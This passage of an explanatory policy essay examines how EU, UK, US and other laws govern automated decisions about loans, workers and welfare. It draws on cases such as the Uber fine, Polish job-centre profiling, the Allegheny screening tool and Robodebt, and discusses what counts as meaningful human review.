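The European Commission proposed changing the article in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, sets the old and new wording side by side. The proposal drops the phrase about a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. Instead, a decision may rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. Under the proposal, a decision can also be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision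 could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The second change matters more. Under the 2017 guidelines, automation is not necessary if there is an equally effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. An applicant can therefore argue that the contract exception does not apply because one of the bank's clerks could have made the decision. The new wording would defeat that argument. It would make it much easier for banks to refuse loans by machine without asking for consent, as long as they offered human intervention afterwards. Under the Commission's preamble, a bank with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but this comparison covers only automated methods, not decisions by clerks.

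EDRi strongly opposes reopening the article and argues that the new structure would make automated decisions seem normal in areas such as employment and finance. That objection is weaker against the first change than against the second, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions and arguably expresses the Court's reading more clearly than the current text.

Europe's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026, and the member states soon began revising it in the Council. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A draft negotiating mandate of June 22, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions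 and sets out the familiar safeguards. But its preamble keeps the Commission's view on contracts, that a bank may leave a decision to software even if a human could also make it. A preamble is not itself binding, but it guides interpretation, so the change could still influence judges.

National ambassadors agreed the mandate on October 21, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The late changes Rijo describes concern trade secrets and the burden on small companies. But the June text was a draft, and its wording on Article 22 may have changed since.

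The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed over 1,000 amendments to the package, by Rijo's count. Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Until the two agree, the present Article 22 remains in force, and regulators are enforcing it, as the €825 million fine on Uber shows.

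### The British alternative

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 5, 2026.

| Question | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|
| May a lender refuse a loan by machine, using ordinary data? | Only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents | Yes, on most legal grounds for using personal data |
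| And using sensitive data? | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law requires it and there is a substantial public interest |
| What counts as human involvement? | Left to guidelines and courts | It must be "meaningful"; ministers can add detail |
| What can the applicant obtain afterwards? | An explanation, human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Information about the decision, human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest |

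Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is similar to asking how strongly a lender draws on a score. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them, because the Court delivered it after Brexit.

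The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, described meaningful review in AI guidance that predates the new articles. It said reviewers should actively weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. That could give lenders certainty, or it could let a minister declare a fairly cursory review meaningful.

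The British law mainly moves the human from before the decision to after it. A lender can refuse someone within a minute, without asking whether a clerk could have decided instead, provided that it informs the applicant and offers a review. This saves work on applications that nobody would dispute. It also means that the lender's mistakes will mostly stand unless applicants object, and that the applicant has to raise the severance payment that a branch adviser would have noticed.

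Another gap in both the EU article and the British ones is that they cover only solely automated decisions, so a bank that adds a clerk with real influence no longer has to give applicants these safeguards. An applicant refused because of a clerk's bad gut feeling has no right to a review under these articles.

For consumer credit, the EU has partly filled this gap with Directive 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. Züger and colleagues expect it to put more emphasis on human decision-making. The directive gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their finances "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A customer with a red light can ask for a review without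 first proving that the adviser merely passed it on.

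## Suspending and dismissing workers: the Uber case and new duties on employers

Article 22 also covers decisions about work. On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software shut drivers out of their accounts. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States.

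### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged suspected fraud or the driver's ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated the account if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

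*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. In both cases the software was inferring a driver's intentions. A driver may take a longer route because a road is closed, and the location data may look the same as for a fraudulent detour.

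Even an accurate detector produces many false flags if fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers commit fraud. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest drivers would flag 900 fraudulent drivers and 1,980 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged drivers would be honest. Uber's software may have done much better than this invented example, but a flag alone is weak grounds for stopping someone's income.

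The case began in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, a human rights organisation called the Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint in 2020 on behalf of 171 Uber drivers and added to it in 2021. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over and worked with the French one. The complaint also covered other matters, and had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

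The third decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that nobody at Uber took part in these deactivations, which made them solely automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It also says Uber has since stopped the violations. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the legal maximum at about €1.78 billion, or 4% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, so the €825 million fine is a little under half the maximum.

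Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has yet ruled on it. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation. Even if that is true, the suspensions took effect without human involvement, and a driver who is cleared a week later has still lost a week's income. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

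The two sides also disagree about the facts. The authority says that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, while Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber says it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This wording is hard to reconcile with Uber's claim that it never did so, although it may be the reporter's.

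Uber calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber also says the policies ended years ago, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). This is a better argument for a lower fine than for none, since the drivers did lose the income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them.

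### What the Amsterdam court wanted to know about the reviewers

In an earlier case, Uber could cite review by its staff. Four drivers had permanently lost their accounts for alleged fraud and sued with the support of Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers' data rights. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Uber said two members of its risk team then investigated, following protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output, and both had to agree before it closed an account.

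In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description as evidence of meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on April 4, 2023, as the barrister Turner (2023) notes. It held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act" for three of the four drivers, so the decisions about them were solely automated and broke Article 22.

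Uber described a procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had actually done. The reviewers worked in Kraków, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, according to a passage quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Uber also had not explained how the reviewers influenced these decisions. Nobody had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account.

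The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said, without dispute, that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview might reveal, for example, the reason for a detour. But the court was deciding whether a person had taken part, not whether that person was right, so an interviewer who had already made up their mind might also satisfy the test.

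A company that wants to pass this test should record who reviewed each flag, what else they looked at, whether they spoke to the worker, and how often reviewers cleared someone. Without knowing how often Uber's reviewers cleared drivers, nobody can tell whether its two-person reviews protected innocent drivers or only delayed their removal.

The court ruled in two related cases on the same day, one about Uber drivers' access to their data and the other about Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange reports that Ola had to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions about work and fares. It also says that neither company convinced the court that people played a meaningful part in decisions to dismiss workers, set pay or allocate work. The fourth driver's case is an exception to that claim, and Worker Info Exchange had reason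 to read the rulings broadly because it was on the claimants' side.

These rulings also changed which decisions count as significant. In 2021 the lower court found that the drivers had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected them significantly, but it reached the opposite conclusion about Ola's automatic penalties and deductions (EU Law Analysis, 2021). On appeal, the court considered the cumulative effect of Uber's pricing system, which sets the fare for every passenger. A single fare may matter little, but together the fares determine what a driver earns. If other courts adopt this reasoning, Article 22 could cover many routine decisions that no manager would think to review individually.

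Uber and Ola argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that it would help people evade its fraud checks. The court ruled that these concerns did not justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, reads them as requiring companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their overall weights. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so a driver whose case received a real human review may learn less about the software. Metikoš prefers the broader approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated.

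The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning their case. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

### One dismissal under three new rules

Newer laws place duties directly on employers and platforms. Suppose a delivery platform employs a courier, and its software compares her phone's location with the addresses where she reports leaving parcels. It flags her for fraud because her phone was 400 metres from one of those addresses. A supervisor sees "fraud probability 87%" above a button marked "confirm", clicks it after thirty seconds, and ends her contract the same day. She had delivered the parcel, but her phone had lost its signal in an underground car park.

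The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law, and the courier would rely on her own country's version.

Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It also covers suspensions, so a platform that copied Uber's old system would break it even if someone reviewed every suspension the next morning.

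The courier's platform would say it complied, because the supervisor is human and made the decision. The directive sets no minimum time for a review, but it requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. The directive also protects staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. If the supervisor has 400 flags to clear that day, the platform will struggle to show it has enough staff. A court that followed the Amsterdam reasoning would probably also ask what the supervisor knew beyond the 87%.

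Article 11 may help the courier more, because it applies to decisions that software merely supported, so she need not prove that the supervisor approved the dismissal without really considering it. The platform has to give her written reasons no later than the day the dismissal takes effect, and offer her a contact person to discuss them with. She could mention the car park when asking for a review, though she would already have lost her job by then. The platform must reply to that request in writing within two weeks. If the dismissal infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

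California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, and it applies from July 1, 2027. Kobie (2026) reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, cited workers mistakenly fired because of workplace software.

Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year, out of about 2,500. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an Amazon lawyer wrote in 2018 that the company's productivity system automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that a machine fired anyone and said that supervisors could override the process. If both of Amazon's accounts were accurate, its supervisors were on the loop.

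Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the system's output with other information, such as personnel records, the worker's own work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

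The supervisor looked only at the flag, so the courier's dismissal would break this rule. It might have been lawful if the supervisor had spent ten minutes asking the customer whether the parcel arrived, but that would also have revealed the mistake. A weaker check might miss it. For example, if the courier's personnel file contains two earlier flags from the same software, a supervisor could treat them as corroboration, although all three might result from the same poor phone signal. SB 947 would work better if reviewers had to use evidence from outside the system whose output they are checking.

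The courier would receive a notice after her dismissal and could ask for a description of the data the system used. She could not sue under the act. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. If a proper review costs the employer $50 in staff time and each dismissal counts as one violation, skipping the review saves money unless the chance of a $500 penalty exceeds 10%. Large employers may still comply to avoid bad publicity or other lawsuits.

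Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it in November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that, when applied to hiring, these rules presume that a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while making that decision.

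The employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the software's output also helps. In one example in the rules, a manager interviews every candidate, reviews their work and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by documenting the review. A manager who simply hires the candidate at the top of the list cannot rebut it.

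If the same test applies to the courier's dismissal, the employer would fail it, because the supervisor read only the flag and took thirty seconds. Failing the test would not make the dismissal unlawful, because the presumption settles only whether the law covers the software. The employer would then have to explain the software's role to the courier within 30 days. If she asked for more information, it would have to answer within 15 days. If she asked for a human review, it would have to confirm within 10 days and finish within 45, and the reviewer could not use AI.

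Colorado's rules could not help her yet because they are not final, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge decides a challenge to the law by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation.

| | EU Platform Work Directive | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties apply | A platform uses software to take or support a decision about a worker | An employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | Software materially influences the decision; presumed if the decision-maker saw its output |
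| What the human must do | Take the decision, with authority to override the software | Corroborate the output with other information | Review other information independently, if the employer wants to rebut the presumption |
| What the courier can get afterwards | Written reasons and a review | A notice and a description of the data | An account of the software's role and a human review without AI |
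| Is thirty seconds enough? | Doubtful | No, if the supervisor checks nothing else | No, if the employer wants to rebut the presumption |

The burden of proof may matter most to the courier. She cannot know how long the supervisor looked at her case or what was on the screen, but the employer can easily find out. Colorado makes the employer produce that evidence, as the Amsterdam court did. In California, an employer might say that it did not "primarily" rely on the software. She would then receive no notice and might never learn that the software had flagged her.

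### Employers' objections

Employers object that these duties add up. Danielle Ochs, an employment lawyer quoted by SmarterArticles, says it is unrealistic to have to jump through "10 hoops" for each tool. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 for a similar reason, because it required notices from businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools". SB 947 partly addresses this objection by dropping the requirement to tell workers in advance, and its duty to corroborate applies only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. Software that only plans delivery routes would not trigger that duty. But without advance notice, workers learn about the software only after it has harmed them.

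Speed is a more serious objection, particularly for platforms. A driver who is stealing from passengers can do a lot of damage before someone reviews the case, and the directive requires a human decision even for a short suspension. A platform could keep staff on call for dangerous cases, but that would be expensive for a small company. A law could instead allow an automatic suspension of a few hours, with pay, while someone investigates. Few honest workers would lose much, and the platform would have a reason to investigate quickly.

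Employers also argue that explaining a flag teaches dishonest workers how to avoid the next one. But to dispute a flag, the courier needs to know only which parcel the platform says she failed to deliver and where it says her phone was, not what distance triggers an alert.

Finally, supervisors who see only the software's output may well judge fraud no better than the software does. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who adjusted a model's predictions made them slightly worse. A supervisor who telephones the driver has new information. In the earlier example of 100,000 drivers, suppose such calls clear 70% of the honest drivers whom the software flagged, but also 10% of the flagged fraudsters. The platform would then keep 90 fraudsters it could have removed, and 1,386 honest drivers would keep their jobs.

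## Social welfare: officials who decide with a score in front of them

Welfare officials, like Uber's fraud reviewers, may approve an algorithm's result without really deciding anything. But they have legal duties that private companies do not, because they use public powers. Many frontline officials have discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their everyday choices add up to policy. In Poland, the labour ministry tried to control those choices with software.

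### Polish job centres: overrides allowed but rare

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the first was for people likely to find work quickly, and people in the second got most of the training and other support. The third, with about 30% of the unemployed, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

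*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how the software scored people using 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a clerk asked the other 16 questions in an interview, choosing each answer from a list. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software weighted and added the points, compared the total with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile. The clerk could accept or change the recommendation, but had to give reasons only for a change.

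Clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles, and just under 1% in early figures. AlgorithmWatch says this was because most clerks lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The override rate understates the clerks' influence, because some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person, while many others accepted the computer's result. Adjusting the answers could help someone the questionnaire described badly, but it left no record of disagreement, and getting that help depended on which clerk the person met.

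The ministry wanted a standard method because programme places were scarce and it had no direct authority over the local offices that allocated them. In 2011, fewer than 13 of every 100 unemployed people got a place on any programme, although about 90% belonged to groups with legal priority. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the ministry adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect "hundreds of thousands of people". It set these shares without analysing people's needs or their chances of finding work. A clerk who overrode a profile was therefore often disagreeing with a budget decision rather than a forecast.

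The questionnaire also left out much of what a clerk might hear. It accepted only one main reason for registering, so someone who wanted both health insurance and a job had to choose. Another question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "nothing" as a sign of a good attitude, even working without a contract, which Polish labour law forbids.

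In Poland, the ministry and the employment services made many of the important choices, mostly before parliament passed the law. Scholars had instead expected programmers to gain power when governments turn laws into code.

In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless for their daily work. State auditors found it ineffective and warned that it could discriminate, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the minister. The government abolished profiling the following year.

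### Allegheny County: a test with wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from two models that use public records, such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance of another report about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

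A technical fault let researchers test whether workers followed wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a family's history, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

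Workers were good at compensating for scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem justified, since more than half led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool flagged by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the wrong flags but also about a third of the right ones. If a correct flag always meant that an investigation was needed, reviewing flags this way would reduce errors only if more than about 44% of them were wrong. But the score estimates long-term risk, which is only one reason to investigate, so a worker may sensibly close a high-scoring case because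 someone visited the family last month.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an extended study of 23,626 reports, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) caution that the fault did not affect cases at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more serious trouble, in ways that workers could hear on the phone, so workers may have made up for the errors without noticing them. The study also found a hint of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate when the tool wrongly displayed a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, too few to be confident of either result.

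The workers also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool alone would have made it. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine percentage points, the same as before. If the county had automatically investigated the same number of reports, choosing those with the highest scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. The gap was smaller because the workers also considered things other than the score, not because they followed the score less for one group than for the other. The smaller gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate.

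Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, who had only the facts the model used, these workers had the caller's account and the original records, which still contained the missing history. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start with the tool will do as well. They also suggest that workers might have found the fault if the screen had shown the figures behind the score. But workers who trusted those figures might have stopped checking the records.

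### Robodebt: checking left to the recipient

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Before it began, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme replaced much of that work with a calculation called income averaging. As the Australian legal magazine LSJ explains, the welfare department took a person's annual income from tax records, converted it to a fortnightly average and compared this with the income the person had declared each fortnight.

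Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 (13 × A$2,000) averaged A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden that amount in every fortnight for which she claimed benefits. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Her payslips could prove she had declared her income correctly, but she had to find them, and they might be several years old. The law clinic director Joel Townsend told LSJ that this shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient.

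The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

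Putting an official back into the Robodebt process would not have been enough, because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, whether software or an official reads it. Later versions of the scheme involved staff more, as BTW Media points out. Yet in 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

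The government settled a class action in 2020, and a court approved a further settlement in June 2026. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), Robodebt has now cost the government over A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme unlawfully claimed. The compensation will go to about 125,000 people, and the government plans to exempt it from tax and from the income tests for benefits, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. Without the exemption from income tests, the payments could reduce people's benefits.

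The commission made 57 recommendations. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and publish the underlying rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also wanted staff to contact recipients before removing a marker that identifies them as vulnerable, instead of letting the marker expire automatically.

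### What helps staff oversee a system

Most research on failed oversight attributes it to human psychology, especially automation bias. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) argues that this neglects the conditions in which caseworkers work. It draws on a study of the Polish tool to identify four types of factors that affect oversight, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

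The cases above contain examples of each. Polish policy provided so few places on programmes that a better profile often made little difference. The organisation gave clerks too little time and made them afraid of their supervisors. The technology required an explanation only from clerks who disagreed with the score, and it hid the scoring formula from them. In Allegheny County, many workers had professional experience of deciding without the tool. Managers can change most of these conditions, whereas telling clerks to be less biased is unlikely to achieve much. The research project AUTO-WELF (2025) points out that the conditions can also change when a new system arrives, because caseworkers often get new tasks and responsibilities at the same time.

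Staff who have good conditions for disagreeing with an algorithm don't necessarily improve the results. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service in 2022. An algorithm used 26 facts about each jobseeker to predict their chance of finding work, and recommended either independent job search or some form of support. Caseworkers saw the recommendation, met the jobseeker remotely and departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases, far more often than the Polish clerks did.

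If support should go to those who need it most, the people left to search alone should be those who would find work anyway. A higher employment rate in that group therefore means better targeting, provided the group stays the same size. But nobody can observe how people who received support would have done without it. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so each caseworker saw a similar mix of people. Some caseworkers left nearly everyone to search alone, and Rambjer used their results to estimate what would have happened if all caseworkers had followed the algorithm.

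The employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower with the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been with the algorithm's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Jobseekers who met caseworkers with high override rates were also less likely to find work overall.

Caseworkers may have had other aims, since the people most at risk of unemployment are not necessarily those a course would help most. When caseworkers recorded that someone had good job prospects and did not need support, they were right more often than they would have been by chance, so bad forecasting can't explain the whole loss. They also corrected the algorithm's bias toward recommending support to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, by giving more of it to people born in Sweden. But this reduced employment among the Swedish-born and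 did not change it among immigrants.

The algorithm was mediocre. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the service replaced it in April 2023. Rambjer could follow jobseekers for at most a year, and some training takes longer to show benefits. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a high override rate indicates good oversight.

The Swedish and American results are compatible because the Allegheny study examined whether people can compensate for a broken tool, while the Swedish study examined whether they improve on a working one. A welfare office might reasonably keep its staff as protection against faults even if they make results slightly worse when the tool works, but it should then find out how much worse.

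### What administrative law adds

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacements, Articles 22A–22D, do not apply once a person has taken a meaningful part in a decision. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, requires that person to decide lawfully whether or not they use software. Its rules vary between countries, but English law has some of the clearest examples.

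Suppose an English job centre used a tool like Poland's. The law lets officials pay for training that is appropriate to a jobseeker's needs. A former warehouse worker asks for a forklift course, but he has a back problem, and the tool puts him in a group that gets no training. An official clicks "accept" and signs the refusal.

An official may not hand a decision over to someone the law has not authorised to make it. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted permission to extract minerals from farmland. The housing minister refused because his policy was to allow this only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it. If the job centre's officials accept every result without considering it, they have arguably handed the decision to whoever designed the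 tool.

Officials may not "fetter" their discretion either, which means applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for items costing less than £25 each. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal because officials may follow a general policy as long as they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The job centre may therefore use a cut-off, but it must consider the warehouse worker's argument for an exception. A court might well find a breach if managers made overrides so risky that no official ever tried one.

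Officials also have to consider the relevant facts of each case. If a doctor has confirmed that the warehouse worker can safely drive a forklift, the official can't ignore this just because the questionnaire has no box for it. Fairness usually requires officials to let him respond to the main points against him, which he can't do if nobody tells him that his back problem decided the matter. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and fairness often require them. Telling him that "the system placed you in group three" would not explain why the course is inappropriate to his needs.

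A decision can satisfy Article 22 and still break these duties. Suppose the official spends an hour on the file, disregards the tool and refuses the course because of an old medical report that the man has never seen. A human clearly made the decision, but the man had no chance to say that the report was out of date.

In Poland, the law listed factors to consider but left job centres to weigh them case by case, and the courts read it the same way, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain. The profiling software gave every answer fixed points, so even a conscientious clerk who studied a profile and agreed with it was relying on a formula that the law did not contain. Parliament could have met the Constitutional Tribunal's objection by listing the data in a statute, but that would not have given the formula a legal basis. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship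 through information technology* that profiling also deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal.

A parliament that wants consistent results can replace officials' discretion with a fixed rule, which also removes the risk that they fetter it. The Swedish findings give this option some support. A fixed rule would handle unusual cases badly, but legislators would at least have to defend it in public. The Polish ministry, by contrast, changed its target shares without telling anyone.

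### The duty to find out

An official can listen carefully and still know too little to decide, and English courts address this through the duty of inquiry, often called the *Tameside* duty after a case reported in 1977. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The education secretary could overrule the council only if he was satisfied that it was acting unreasonably. He believed too little time was left to select pupils properly before the school year began, and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

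The House of Lords ruled against the minister. It held that a council acts unreasonably only if no sensible council would do the same, and that the minister had no adequate grounds for believing this was the case. Under Lord Diplock's version of the test, the decision-maker must "ask himself the right question" and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

Robodebt would fail both parts of the English *Tameside* test, although it was an Australian scheme. The right question was how much someone earned in each fortnight, but averaging showed only what they would have earned if their income had never varied. Payslips or an employer's records would have shown the actual amounts. The duty to inquire also falls on the public body, so it could not claim a debt and leave the recipient to disprove it.

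A legal argument from 2026 extends the duty to software, so that it covers what officials knew about the system that advised them. An official who relies on a score needs to know what it predicts. In Allegheny County, for example, a score of 19 indicates a high risk of future removal or another report, not a high probability that the caller is telling the truth. The official may also need to know which records the tool uses, how often it is wrong, and whether it works badly for people like the one concerned. If a county knew that its tool was reading some families' histories as zero but did not tell its hotline staff, the staff could not weigh the score properly.

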